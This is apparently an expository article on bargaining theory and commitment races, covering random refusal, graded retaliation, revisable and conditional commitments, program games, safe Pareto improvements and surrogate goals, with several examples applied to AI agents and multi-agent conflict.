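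How often the responder has to refuse depends on what a failed bargain costs the other side. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post calculated this for the prisoner's dilemma, where the fallback is 8 each. If agent 1 accepts the division of 11 and 13 with 80% probability, agent 2 averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, exactly what it would have had at agent 1's fair point. Accepting slightly less often makes the unfair demand unprofitable. In general, the highest safe probability of accepting is

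(fair share − fallback)/(demand − fallback),

with all three measured by what the demanding side would get. If a clash leaves the demanding side with nothing, the responder can accept a demand of 60 just under 83% of the time. If a clash would cost it 100 points, the responder can accept almost 94% of the time. An agent that doesn't know how much the other side fears conflict can't calculate this probability, and may accept too often.

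Proposers can use the same approach. *Ultimatum game* considers a responder that accepts nothing below $9. The proposer can offer $5 anyway, or offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the responder averages less than $5. The article recommends this even against a robot with a fixed program, if somebody designed the robot, which matches the earlier argument for refusing "rocks". It makes an exception for natural features of the environment, because rejecting a field for yielding an "unfair" amount of grain would achieve nothing.

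According to the article, Yudkowsky was responding to Armstrong's proof that a bargaining solution can't avoid all waste without giving agents a reason to lie about their preferences. Random refusal was meant to waste as little as possible while keeping agents honest. Nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of decision, and the fair point it relies on still has to be chosen by some other method.

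### How often people refuse

People also accept some unfair offers and reject others. The article compares the proposed rule with acceptance rates from one experiment.

| Offer out of $10 | Share of people who accept | Proposer's average gain | Highest safe acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% |
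| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 56% |

People treat an offer of $4 much as the rule recommends. A proposer who offers $4 loses only 6 cents on average compared with an even split. At $3, the proposer loses $1.65 and the responder loses $3.45, a retaliation rate of roughly 0.5. People seem to forgive small departures from an even split and punish larger ones much more severely than they would need to if everyone else did the same.

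Responders also consider what the proposer could have offered. They are much more willing to accept $2 if the experimenter forbids any higher offer. This suggests that they refuse low offers to punish the proposer's choice, not just because they dislike unequal outcomes.

### How steep the penalty must be

Whether a penalty deters a larger demand depends on how likely that demand is to be compatible with the other side's. None of these papers derives the threshold for linear retaliation, so the algebra that follows is new.

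Suppose an agent is thinking of demanding one more point. Let p be the probability that the other side has demanded little enough to leave room for it. If there is room, the agent gains a point. If there isn't, the overlap grows by a point. When both agents retaliate at rate k, the agent's shortfall then grows by 1/(1 − k). It has also demanded one point more, so its share falls by

1/(1 − k) − 1 = k/(1 − k).

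Demanding the extra point pays if

p > (1 − p) × k/(1 − k),

which simplifies to p > k. At a retaliation rate of 0.5, an agent should ask for more only if it thinks there is a better than even chance that the other side has left room.

A greedy agent can improve its odds by not retaliating. Each extra point it demands that overlaps with the other agent's demand then reduces its share by only k, the penalty rate, so its shortfall grows by 1 + k. If p is the chance that the extra point fits without overlap, demanding it raises the agent's expected share when p > (1 − p)k. At a penalty rate of 0.5, the agent breaks even when that chance is one in three.

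| Retaliation rate (k) | Greed pays above this p if the greedy agent also retaliates | Greed pays above this p if it doesn't | Loss if two agents demand 51 each and both retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 47% | 38 |

Raising the retaliation rate from 0 to 0.1 adds less than half a point to the loss from two demands of 51, and it deters any agent that thinks the chance of finding room for a larger demand is below 9%. Raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 32 points to the loss, but against a greedy agent that doesn't retaliate, it raises that threshold only from 33% to 47%. Very high rates therefore seem to add too much loss for the extra deterrence they provide.

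A rate of 0.1 may still be too low if agents are very uncertain about each other, because it encourages larger demands. Suppose each thinks the other's demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60. Each will raise its demand until the chance that it fits with the other's drops to the penalty rate, k. At a rate of 0.5, both demand 50 and lose nothing. At a rate of 0.1, both demand 58, overlap by 16 points, and lose almost 20.

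These thresholds apply to small increases. The penalty stops growing once demands are large enough, because an agent can't fall short by more than it demanded. At a rate of 0.5, an agent that demanded 50 can destroy at most 25 points in retaliation. An opponent that also retaliates gets 25 whether it demands 75 or 100, so the penalty gives it no reason to stop at 75.

### Who pays for deterrence

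Once the demands are fixed, an agent can't gain by retaliating, so the only benefit of retaliation is its effect on what others demand. But an agent that commits before learning anything about its opponent can respond only to the retaliation rate it expects. If agent 2 secretly chooses a rate of zero, agent 1's demand stays the same. If both demand 51 and agent 1 retaliates at a rate of 0.5, agent 2 gets 48 by not retaliating and 47 by retaliating at the same rate. Each agent would therefore like to leave deterrence to the others, an incentive that a commenter on Yudkowsky's post also noticed. Whatever the other side does, each agent does better with a smaller penalty, so both penalties shrink towards zero and the outcome approaches Armstrong's.

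Visible commitments would help with this, since agent 1 could then adjust its demand to agent 2's actual rate. But if agent 2 sees that agent 1 has irrevocably demanded 70, it does best to ask for 30. At a rate of 0.5, insisting on 50 would leave it with only 10. The penalty discourages overlaps, but agents can avoid an overlap by yielding to an unfair demand as well as by moderating their own. As in the original Nash demand game, every division that uses up the whole pie is an equilibrium. Graded retaliation protects a fair division only if agents hold to their fair points after seeing the other side's demand, or never look at it.

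### When the chance of settlement tapers off

A penalty can also be a rising chance that the whole bargain fails. Nash modified the demand game this way in 1953, making the chance of settlement taper off as the overlap grows. He used the taper to select an equilibrium, so he was interested in the limit where it becomes infinitely steep. Gentler tapers also matter for agents that can choose how to respond to an overlap.

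Suppose the chance of settlement is exp(−overlap/0.6), with the overlap as a fraction of the pie. An agent that demands d₁ against a demand of d₂ expects

d₁ × exp(−(d₁ + d₂ − 1)/0.6).

Slightly raising a demand increases the agent's share at a proportional rate of 1/d₁ and reduces the chance of settlement at a proportional rate of 1/0.6. These effects balance when d₁ is 0.6, so both agents demand 60%. The gentle taper, which was meant to make overlaps less harmful, therefore leads them to overlap by 20 percentage points. The chance of settlement is exp(−0.2/0.6), or about 72%, and each agent gets 43% of the pie on average. If both had demanded half, each would have received 50% for certain.

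The result for other tapers follows from the same calculation, with 0.6 replaced by a number c that is larger for gentler tapers.

| c | Each agent demands | Chance of settlement | Each agent's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 47% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 72% | 43% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 96% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If c is below 0.5, the taper is steep enough to prevent overlaps in equilibrium, but it no longer determines how the agents divide the pie. Any division that gives both at least c is an equilibrium. When c is 0.3, for example, they could settle on a 70–30 split as easily as a 50–50 split. A steeper taper allows more equilibrium divisions, which may make it easier for the agents to expect different ones.

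In *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) analyse a taper that is closer to Nash's idea. The chance of settlement hardly falls for very small overlaps and then drops quickly, so agents gain by demanding slightly too much, and their demands always overlap in equilibrium. If the chance of settlement is exp(−overlap²/ε), their demands add up to (1 + √(1 + 4ε))/2 times the whole. With ε at about 0.02, each demands 51% and they settle 98% of the time. With ε at 0.24, each demands 60% and they settle 85% of the time. As ε shrinks to zero, the overlap disappears and they approach an even split.

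Nash took this as a reason to expect the even split. Duman and Trockel show that the argument depends on treating both players alike. If an overlap reduces one player's expected payoff more slowly than the other's, the same procedure selects a division that favours the player with the gentler taper. By adjusting the two tapers, they can make it select any efficient division in which both players get something. They also quote the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who considered Nash's argument ingenious and mathematically sound but wrote that they "fail to see why it is relevant". The argument is more clearly relevant when agents design their own commitments, but each agent would then want a taper that favours itself.

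Bargainers might also be more cautious if compatible demands could fail by accident. Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, considers a buyer and seller whose intermediary misreports both prices by a random amount. Suppose an object is worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and each error can be as large as 5. In the only equilibrium in which they might trade, the seller asks for about 46 and the buyer offers about 54, so each demands only about 46% of the gains. Neither gets the remaining 8 points, but without that gap, errors would be more likely to make compatible prices incompatible. They therefore ask for too little, whereas under Nash's taper players ask for too much because some overlapping demands are tolerated.

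Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reaches a similar conclusion about gentle penalties without using explicit demands. Two players each choose how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share of the pie but makes a breakdown more likely. If the chance of breakdown rises in proportion to their combined toughness, half of their negotiations fail and they split the pie evenly in the rest, so each gets a quarter of the pie on average. If the chance rises with the square of their combined toughness, a third fail, and with the fifth power, a sixth fail. With higher powers, the risk rises more sharply at the point where each player decides whether to be tougher, so they stop at a lower risk of breakdown.

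Rasmusen's players end up with equal shares because a player with a larger share would have more to lose from a breakdown, and so less reason to be tough. This is an advantage of penalties that put the whole bargain at risk. A proportional penalty takes more from a greedy agent if it stands to gain more, while linear retaliation takes the same number of points for each extra point of overlap.

### Rules that scale demands back

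Some economists have looked for payment rules that an arbitrator could apply after two demands clash. Anbarci proposed a graded rule under which each player does best to demand half. Rachmilevitch explains the reasoning behind it. Suppose two players are dividing 100, and player 1 demands 60 while player 2 demands 51. Player 1's demand leaves 40 for player 2, about 78% of what player 2 wants. If player 1 thinks player 2 should settle for 78% of its demand, player 1 can hardly object to getting 78% of its own, or about 47. Likewise, player 2's demand leaves player 1 about 82% of what player 1 wants, so player 2 gets 82% of 51, or about 42.

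If two demands overlap, a player that demands a fraction x of the total against a demand of y gets x(1 − x)/y. For any given y, this formula is largest when x is one half. Against a player that demands 50%, raising one's own demand from 50% to 51% reduces the payoff from 50% to 49.98%, while raising it to 70% reduces the payoff to 42%. The lighter penalty for small overlaps is useful because they are more likely to reflect honest disagreement.

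The rule also gives players less reason to yield. Against a demand of 70, a player that asks for 30 gets 30, but one that asks for 50 gets almost 36. That requires the player that demanded 70 to give up more than the 30 it meant to leave. An arbitrator can enforce this, but an agent committed to demanding 70 may refuse.

Rachmilevitch studies a family of games in which two players demand shares of a dollar. If their demands clash, an arbitrator still pays out the whole dollar and usually gives the greedier player the smaller part, with a severity that varies across the games. Under every setting except the mildest, the only equilibrium is for both players to demand half. Under the mildest, a player that demands the whole dollar still gets 50 cents, and it is also an equilibrium for both players to demand everything. They lose nothing by doing so in this game because the arbitrator splits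 the dollar evenly, but two agents without an arbitrator would be in full conflict over the whole amount.

### How a few pushovers can change everyone's demands

A penalty that works when every agent insists on a fair share can fail when some agents accept less. In the discussion of his 2013 post, Yudkowsky imagined a population in which most agents refuse to take less than their fair share unless the other side loses too, but a few accept exploitative deals. If the penalty is zero, even one exploitable agent gives all the others a reason to demand more.

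For example, suppose 99 out of 100 agents demand 50% and the remaining one demands only 30%. With no penalty, an agent that demands 70% gets 50 points against an ordinary agent and 70 against the one that demands 30%. The average is 50.2, so everyone has a slight incentive to demand 70%. But when two agents who both demand 70% meet, each gets only 30 points, so one agent's low demand has led the others to waste 40% of what they had to share. Going back to 50% wouldn't get an agent any more from opponents who demand 70%, so it has no incentive to lower its demand against them.

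A small penalty is enough to deter larger demands when few agents are pushovers, who accept whatever is left. With one pushover in a hundred, a retaliation rate slightly above 0.01 makes a demand of 70% unprofitable. The required rate rises with the share of pushovers. If a third of the population are pushovers, even a rate of 0.5 barely deters an agent that doesn't retaliate.

Random refusal is more fragile, because it usually leaves the greedy side only slightly worse off. *Ultimatum game* considers an offer of $3, which leaves the proposer with $7. If ordinary responders accept it 70% of the time, the proposer averages $4.90, less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. But some responders may be "doves" who accept it 90% of the time, and against them the proposer averages $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, and the proposer can't tell which, the low offer earns more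 on average than the fair one.

Someone who accepts $3 only 45% of the time refuses far more often than necessary if everyone else does the same. But the extra refusals may make sense if proposers are hoping to find a dove, and the article suggests that this may be why people reject low offers so often.

Ordinary responders can compensate for a few others who accept every offer by refusing slightly more often. If 10% of responders accept everything, the rest can deter a demand for 60% of the pie by accepting it just under 81.5% of the time, instead of just under 83.3%. For a demand of 80%, the figure falls from 62.5% to about 58%. The ordinary responders lose more deals as a result. Once slightly more than half of all responders accept everything, a proposer does better by demanding 99% than by making a fair offer, even if everybody else always refuses the demand.

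## Commitments that can be revised or withdrawn

In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was "no possibility or chance" that his government would back down on pensions and labour rules. Two months later he accepted pension cuts and a looser labour market in return for an 86-billion-euro rescue. Tatur uses this episode in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* to ask why anyone announces such commitments when most observers doubt they will hold.

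An overlap might do no harm if agents can retreat once they discover it. But a demand that an agent can drop without penalty also puts no pressure on the other side. Economists have therefore studied commitments that an agent can drop only by accepting a penalty, or that hold only some of the time.

### Paying to back down

*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) describes two agents who each demand a share at the same time. An agent can later accept less, but it incurs a penalty that grows the further it retreats, and both agents know these penalties. If their demands are incompatible, they settle on the division that maximizes the product of their gains, after subtracting each agent's penalty from its gain.

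Suppose each point of retreat costs an agent one further point, and agent 2 has demanded 60 out of 100. Agent 1's result depends on its own demand:

| Agent 1 demands | Share it settles for | Cost of retreat | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 45 |
| 46.7 | 46.7 | 0 | 46.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If agent 2 demands 60, agent 1's best reply in the Nash demand game is 40. Here it is about 46.7, because agent 2 will lower its demand to 53.3. Agent 2 incurs a penalty of 6.7 points for this and would have done better to ask for less at the start. The only pair of demands that neither agent regrets is 50 and 50.

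Muthoo shows that, under certain assumptions about the costs, there is always exactly one equilibrium, and that an agent's share rises with its own cost of retreat. Call the costs per point b₁ and b₂. When they are constant, Muthoo's set-up gives agent 1 a share of

(1 + b₁)/(2 + b₁ + b₂).

If agent 1 incurs a penalty of two points for each point it retreats from its demand, and agent 2 a penalty of only one, agent 1 gets 60% of what they are dividing. In equilibrium the two demands add up to exactly 100%, so neither agent has to retreat and neither incurs a penalty.

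The costs of revising or withdrawing a commitment matter when agents misjudge each other. If both agents have the same cost b, their total loss is b times the overlap, up to the full amount they have to divide.

| Cost per point of retreat (b) | Loss from demands of 51 and 51 | Loss from demands of 60 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 |

When agents lose little by retreating, a small overlap does almost no harm. They also share the loss so that the agent who demands more doesn't end up with more. For example, if they demand 70 and 60 and b is 1, each keeps 35.

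But each agent has a reason to increase its own penalty for backing down. If agent 1 raises its penalty from 1 to 5 while agent 2 stays at 1, agent 1's share rises from 50% to 75%. If agent 2 does the same, the split is even again, but an overlap of 20 points now destroys everything. The agents now compete over who would lose more by backing down instead of who commits first.

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes the same danger for two governments that dispute a territory and have each stirred up public opinion at home. The government with less to lose by backing down will probably back down. If both have a great deal to lose, they may reach a stalemate.

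### Stick or accept

Muthoo generously assumes that agents always find the best settlement available after a clash. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, keeps the known costs of backing down but gives each agent only one more decision, whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing. If both accept, they meet halfway and each incurs its cost of backing down.

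In this model, a very large demand can backfire. Suppose an agent again loses one point for each point it retreats, and agent 1 demands 90. Agent 2 can then safely demand 50. If it accepted agent 1's offer, it would gain only 10 points and lose 40, so it will certainly stick to its demand. Agent 1's large demand has therefore made agent 2's commitment credible. Agent 1 can still accept 50, lose 40 and keep 10, which is better than getting nothing.

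With these costs, the less extreme divisions are still possible in equilibrium, and either agent's share can be anywhere from a third to two thirds. If backing down costs nine points for each point conceded, the range narrows to between about 47% and 53%. As the costs grow without limit, only one division remains, in which the agents' gains are proportional to their costs of backing down. This division matches a bargaining solution Kalai proposed in 1977, not the one Nash favoured.

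Higher costs therefore make it easier to predict a compatible demand, and more dangerous to get it wrong. If both agents demand 60 and retreat costs one point per point, they face this choice:

| | Agent 2 sticks | Agent 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 sticks** | 0, 0 | 60, 20 |
| **Agent 1 accepts** | 20, 60 | 40, 40 |

This is again a game of Chicken. Either agent would back down if it knew the other would stick to its demand, but neither knows. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each sticks half the time, and a quarter of the clashes leave both with nothing. With demands of 51 and 51, each sticks only about 4% of the time, and both get nothing in about one clash in 600. The ability to retreat therefore makes clashes fairly safe when the overlap is small, but they remain dangerous when it is large.

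If both agents demand 60 points and each loses more than 2 points for every point it concedes, neither will accept the other's demand. In Muthoo's version, the agents can meet in the middle, so they could still find a worthwhile settlement at any penalty below 5 points per point conceded. Being able to meet in the middle therefore matters about as much as being able to retreat.

An impasse does less damage if the agents can try again. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2021), agents can make new demands after every failure, but only after a delay. Agents who know each other well enough to abandon a wasteful pattern agree at once. Strangers may go through several rounds, starting with extreme demands that soften as agreement approaches. They can't continue indefinitely, because a longer expected delay makes giving in now more attractive. If the agents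 are equally patient and both have a cost of b per point, delay can use up at most b/(2 + b) of the pie, which is a third if b is 1 and 82% if b is 9.

### Commitments that rarely hold

All of this assumes that the agents know what they would lose by backing down. Miettinen (2022) reviews the research in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* and concludes that waste may be unavoidable when commitments are costly and uncertain to succeed. In Tatur's model, the waste can be small if commitments rarely succeed.

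The model has two stages. In the first, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and decide whether to try to commit to it. In the second, if the prices are incompatible, each either insists or compromises. An agent whose attempt to commit succeeded must insist. The other agent can see the attempt, but not whether it succeeded. If both insist, there is no sale. If only one insists, it gets its price, and if both compromise, they settle on a price in the middle.

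Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the agents care only about their share of the gains. In equilibrium, each agent demands 52.5% of the gains, so the demands overlap by 5 points.

| Whose commitment holds | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | An even split |
| One agent's | 9.5% | 52.5 for that agent, 47.5 for the other |
| Both | 0.25% | No deal |

At these demands, an agent that is free to choose does equally well by insisting on its demand or compromising. If it compromises, it gets 50 when the other agent is also free and 47.5 when the other isn't. If it insists, it gets 52.5 when the other is free and nothing when the other isn't. Both choices average 49.875. This keeps demands down, because if one agent asked for a little more, the other would get less from compromising and would then insist whenever it was free to.

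The simplified version of Crawford's model of uncertain commitments has an equilibrium with the same demands. Tatur adds that when the chance that a commitment holds is small enough, every equilibrium without randomized strategies has this form. As that chance shrinks to zero, the overlap disappears and the price approaches the Nash bargaining solution. If commitments held half the time, the chance that both held would be 25%, a hundred times as high as when each holds 5% of the time. But Tatur's result covers only weak commitments, and 50% is well outside that range, so the result doesn't show that agents would behave this way.

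Even very weak commitments have a large effect on how the gains are split. If the seller's attempts to commit succeed 3% of the time and the buyer's 1%, the seller gets close to three quarters of the gains. Skill at haggling, by contrast, forces a side to start with a more modest proposal. If one side can pull the compromise towards its own price, the other has less reason to compromise and more reason to insist.

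Agents therefore have a reason to look for firmer commitments, and Tatur finds that they use the strongest commitment device they have even when they could choose a weaker one. If each side's chance of committing successfully rises from 1% to 10%, the split stays even, but the risk of no deal rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

Milder penalties wouldn't remove that risk. In a more general version of the model, a commitment that takes hold only imposes a penalty for backing down, and this penalty may be small. Even a small penalty is enough to make an agent insist if it is otherwise indifferent between insisting and backing down. Small penalties therefore give as much bargaining power as large ones, as long as there is some chance of a prohibitive one, and they block a deal just as often.

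### When the last agreement becomes the default

Commitments can also expire. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) models two players who divide a new good in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit, for that period only, to a share of at least half. If their commitments clash, neither gets any of that period's good. If only one player commits, that player gets the share it demanded. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they made.

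A concession can therefore do lasting harm, because it becomes the default. Although one victory can bring benefits for years, this need not make fights more likely. Pei proves that when players are patient and lose little by making a commitment, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding exactly half the good in almost every period. In the one-period version, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, nobody commits to demanding less than the whole good.

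Suppose the last division was even. If player 2 commits to half, player 1 gains nothing by demanding everything, because the players lose one period's good and the default stays where it was. The demand succeeds only if player 2 has stayed flexible, and player 2 can then expect to get nothing from then on. Player 2 therefore gives up some payoff to commit to half and protect against that outcome.

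A player would stop committing to half if the other never demanded everything, so each must occasionally do so. But a patient player has so much to lose that a tiny risk is enough to keep it committing to half. Suppose that a player's satisfaction is the square root of its share, that committing lowers its satisfaction by 0.01, and that each period counts for 1% less than the one before. Pei's equations then imply that each player commits to half about 97.6% of the time, stays flexible 2.4% of the time, and demands everything about once in 7,000 periods. Each player gets 0.697 per period, compared with 0.707 from a permanent even split without any commitments. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 0.01 lost each time a player commits.

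This result depends on having many similar bargains. Two AI systems that share computing time every day could lose one day's worth and carry on, but two that are dividing something irreplaceable could not. The result also requires both players to regard half as the safe demand. If each committed to 51% and never backed down, they would destroy the good in every period, and the even default would never apply. The model also has other, more wasteful equilibria.

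### A delay before commitments bind

AI agents might be able to set up a formal chance to reconsider their commitments. A proposed protocol called Boomerang requires them to post each commitment on a shared system that records the time, such as a public ledger or a register run by an international body. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, which nobody can shorten. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw, which it reveals afterwards. An agent whose delay ends later can make its decision depend on what the earlier agent decides.

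Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice posts a demand for 60%, and a second later Bob, who hasn't seen it yet, posts the same demand. Normally the two demands would conflict. Under the protocol, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw if Alice confirms. Alice confirms, and Bob takes 40%.

Alice can exploit Bob's willingness to withdraw. The protocol avoids a clash by making it sensible for the later agent to yield, so if Alice had demanded 90%, Bob's best choice would still have been to withdraw and take the remaining 10%. The race therefore becomes a race to post first, and winning it becomes safer. The protocol's designer accepts this, and aims for a single race at the start, after which speed gives no further advantage. This would help two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% only because news of the other's demand travels slowly, but not an agent that is always slower than its rivals.

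Bob could also refuse to play his part and confirm regardless, hoping that Alice will withdraw instead. To succeed, he has to convince her before her own delay ends. The protocol tries to prevent this by letting anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment, so if Bob told Alice, she could cancel his. But Bob could announce his decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to seal and submit it for him. If the intermediary never reveals how it sealed the decision, nobody can cancel it, and Alice may well believe him. The designer leaves this problem open.

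A critic of the protocol argued that whoever commits first would prefer an ordinary commitment that can't be withdrawn. The reply was that Alice loses nothing by using the protocol, since her commitment becomes final before Bob's does. This seems right if Bob is bound to use it too. An agent that expects to post second has more reason to commit outside the protocol, so the protocol needs a system that nearly everyone uses and that makes outside commitments hard to make or hard to believe.

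Another rule lets the agents improve on a hasty result. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, if Bob swerves, Alice gains 10 and Bob loses 20 because he wrecks his paintwork. Bob might offer to declare her the braver driver and pay her 1 if they both stop. She would then gain 11, and he would lose only 1. The rule lets Alice withdraw her commitment on condition that Bob confirms his offer. But she might reject the offer and wait for a better one, and if she does so just before her delay ends, Bob may not have time to reply. The designer suggests a deadline for new offers, but the agents could exploit that deadline too.

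### Revising a plan when new possibilities come to mind

A delay of a minute or a month is useful only if the agents know what to reconsider. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, is about agents that commit before an important possibility has occurred to them, such as an unfamiliar view of fairness. Their proposal builds on the updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before learning about its situation. When an open-minded version of this agent thinks of a new possibility, it estimates the probability it should have given that possibility at the start, and switches to the policy that would then have looked best.

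They illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which the other driver can predict what Alice will do. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves, and nothing if the other driver swerves. At first she plans never to swerve, because she assumes that any driver who predicts this will swerve. When the other driver keeps coming, it occurs to her that some drivers may be "crazy" and never swerve, whatever they predict.

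An ordinary agent would swerve at this point, so any driver could bully it. Alice instead considers what share of drivers she should have expected to be crazy. If it is below 10%, she keeps to her plan of never swerving, and if it is above 10%, she swerves. At 5%, for example, she loses 0.5 on average by never swerving and 1 by swerving. At 20%, her average loss from never swerving rises to 2, so she swerves.

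Above that threshold, a sane driver can exploit her by behaving like a crazy one, because it predicts that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues also describe a version of Alice that refuses to revise her plan whenever revising would let her be exploited. This version deters the sane drivers but crashes into the crazy ones. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that looks best at the start, and they prefer following that policy. With 20% crazy drivers, doing so leaves Alice a point better off on average, even though the sane 80% exploit her.

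Her protection therefore depends on how she makes her estimate. Her plan would be worth little if seeing one reckless driver could persuade her that she should always have expected many. Kokotajlo objects that agents would compete to commit to outlandish strategies so that others revise their starting assumptions and give in. The reply is that an agent can gain only by drawing Alice's attention to something she would have wanted to consider from the beginning. That limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since the threats she would have wanted to know about include those she would have given in to.

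Under this proposal, agents could still race to stop revising their policies. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent might prefer to fix its policy permanently if others found a fixed policy easier to simulate, and so easier to believe. An agent that did this early would recreate the original problem, because its commitment would reflect only what it had thought of by then.

### Thinking about the other side later

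Kokotajlo has suggested a more modest first step. Before an AI makes any demand, it could change itself so that it keeps learning and reasoning but avoids thinking in detail about what hostile or exploitative agents might do. It would lift this restriction once it had worked out and adopted a good way of bargaining. Human designers could likewise leave the choice of bargaining strategy to later, more capable systems.

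An agent like this restricts what it pays attention to but can still change its demand. Others can't exploit its willingness to revise, because it revises its ideas about bargaining in general without responding to anyone's threats. This resembles the advice to think carefully about a compatible demand before looking at the other side's commitment, except that the agent makes sure it can't look too soon.

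To protect an AI from exploitation, Kokotajlo imagines giving it a built-in test for exploitative deals, which it applies to every option it considers. An opponent that could simulate the AI might search for unfair deals that pass the test. Kokotajlo thinks the test could also treat any deal found by such a search as exploitation, so the AI would be vulnerable mainly to opponents that simulated it without its knowledge. If an opponent has already bound itself to an unfair demand and won't reconsider, the AI would avoid being exploited but might still end up in a damaging fight.

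The deadline here is the moment when the AI learns too much about the others. Suppose two AIs each plan to spend a month studying bargaining theory. If one stops after three days and publicly commits to 70%, the other has to ignore the news or cut its preparation short. The restriction works best if both adopt it before either has anything to announce. Kokotajlo expects that capable AIs will probably handle these problems better than people do, but accepts that AIs that defer to people would do only about as well as those people.

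## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

An agent that revises its demand after a clash rewards whoever holds out longer. A conditional commitment instead specifies in advance how the agent will respond to each commitment the other side might have made, so the agent can react to a clash without changing its mind.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each agent submits a program to act for it. The agents submit their programs at the same time, so neither can adapt its program to the other's. However, each program can read the other's code before acting and choose its action based on what it reads.

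In one round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Without programs, both defect. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) cites a program that the economist Preston McAfee described in 1984. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both agents submit it, both get 3. An agent that switches to a program that always defects gets only 2, because the code no longer matches and the other program defects too. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

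Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) and Adam Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved much more general results of this kind, known as folk theorems. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that conditional commitments can support any achievable outcome in equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least what it could guarantee by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is enough to suggest cooperation, because both players expect mutual defection otherwise and both prefer mutual cooperation to it.

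Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment do much less to determine the outcome when agents divide a pie. No agent can guarantee itself a positive share, so every division is an equilibrium, as in the Nash demand game. Two agents could both submit a program that takes 50 if the codes match and otherwise demands everything. They could also both submit a program that gives 60 to agent 1 and 40 to agent 2 if the codes match, and otherwise demands everything. If one agent submits the first program and the other submits the second, the codes don't match and both demand everything.

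Programs can also clash when both agents have chosen sensibly. DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to both. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting. Suppose the first assistant expects the second to use a program that requests slot 2 but accepts slot 1 if the other program always insists on it. The first assistant's best choice is then to always insist on slot 1. If the second assistant reasons the same way about slot 2, both insist and the owners don't meet.

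### Keeping the demands and changing the consequences

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter which strategies the agents would otherwise have used. The agents keep their original demands but make failure less harmful, so they don't have to agree on what is fair or on how the bargaining would have gone.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the formal idea with an example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to claim the desert or hold back, and whether to raise an army or send only the country's leader. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions will raise one. If both then claim the desert, they fight a devastating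 war.

The parliaments can jointly tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same choice with the same stakes as before, so the parliaments can expect the same decisions. Where there would have been a war, two leaders now make rival claims and nobody gets hurt. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one, because a country without an army would otherwise be defenseless against one that had kept its own.

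This argument depends on two fairly mild assumptions: that commissions never choose an option that is worse in every case, and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of the payoffs. Even with these assumptions, as Oesterheld himself has pointed out, the new instructions are only shown to be better than telling the commissions to play the original game as well as they can. A parliament might prefer something else, such as ordering its commission to claim the desert with an army no matter what.

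### Surrogate goals and simulated wars

An agent can also change what others will threaten by adopting a surrogate goal, which means caring about something that nobody cared about before. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the new goal to a honeypot, because it is meant to attract threats away from the things that matter. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

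Suppose an AI runs a power grid, and a rival threatens to damage the grid unless the AI hands over some computing time. If the AI's designers have also made it dislike the publication of a certain meaningless number, the rival can threaten to publish that number instead. If the AI refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the grid is not damaged.

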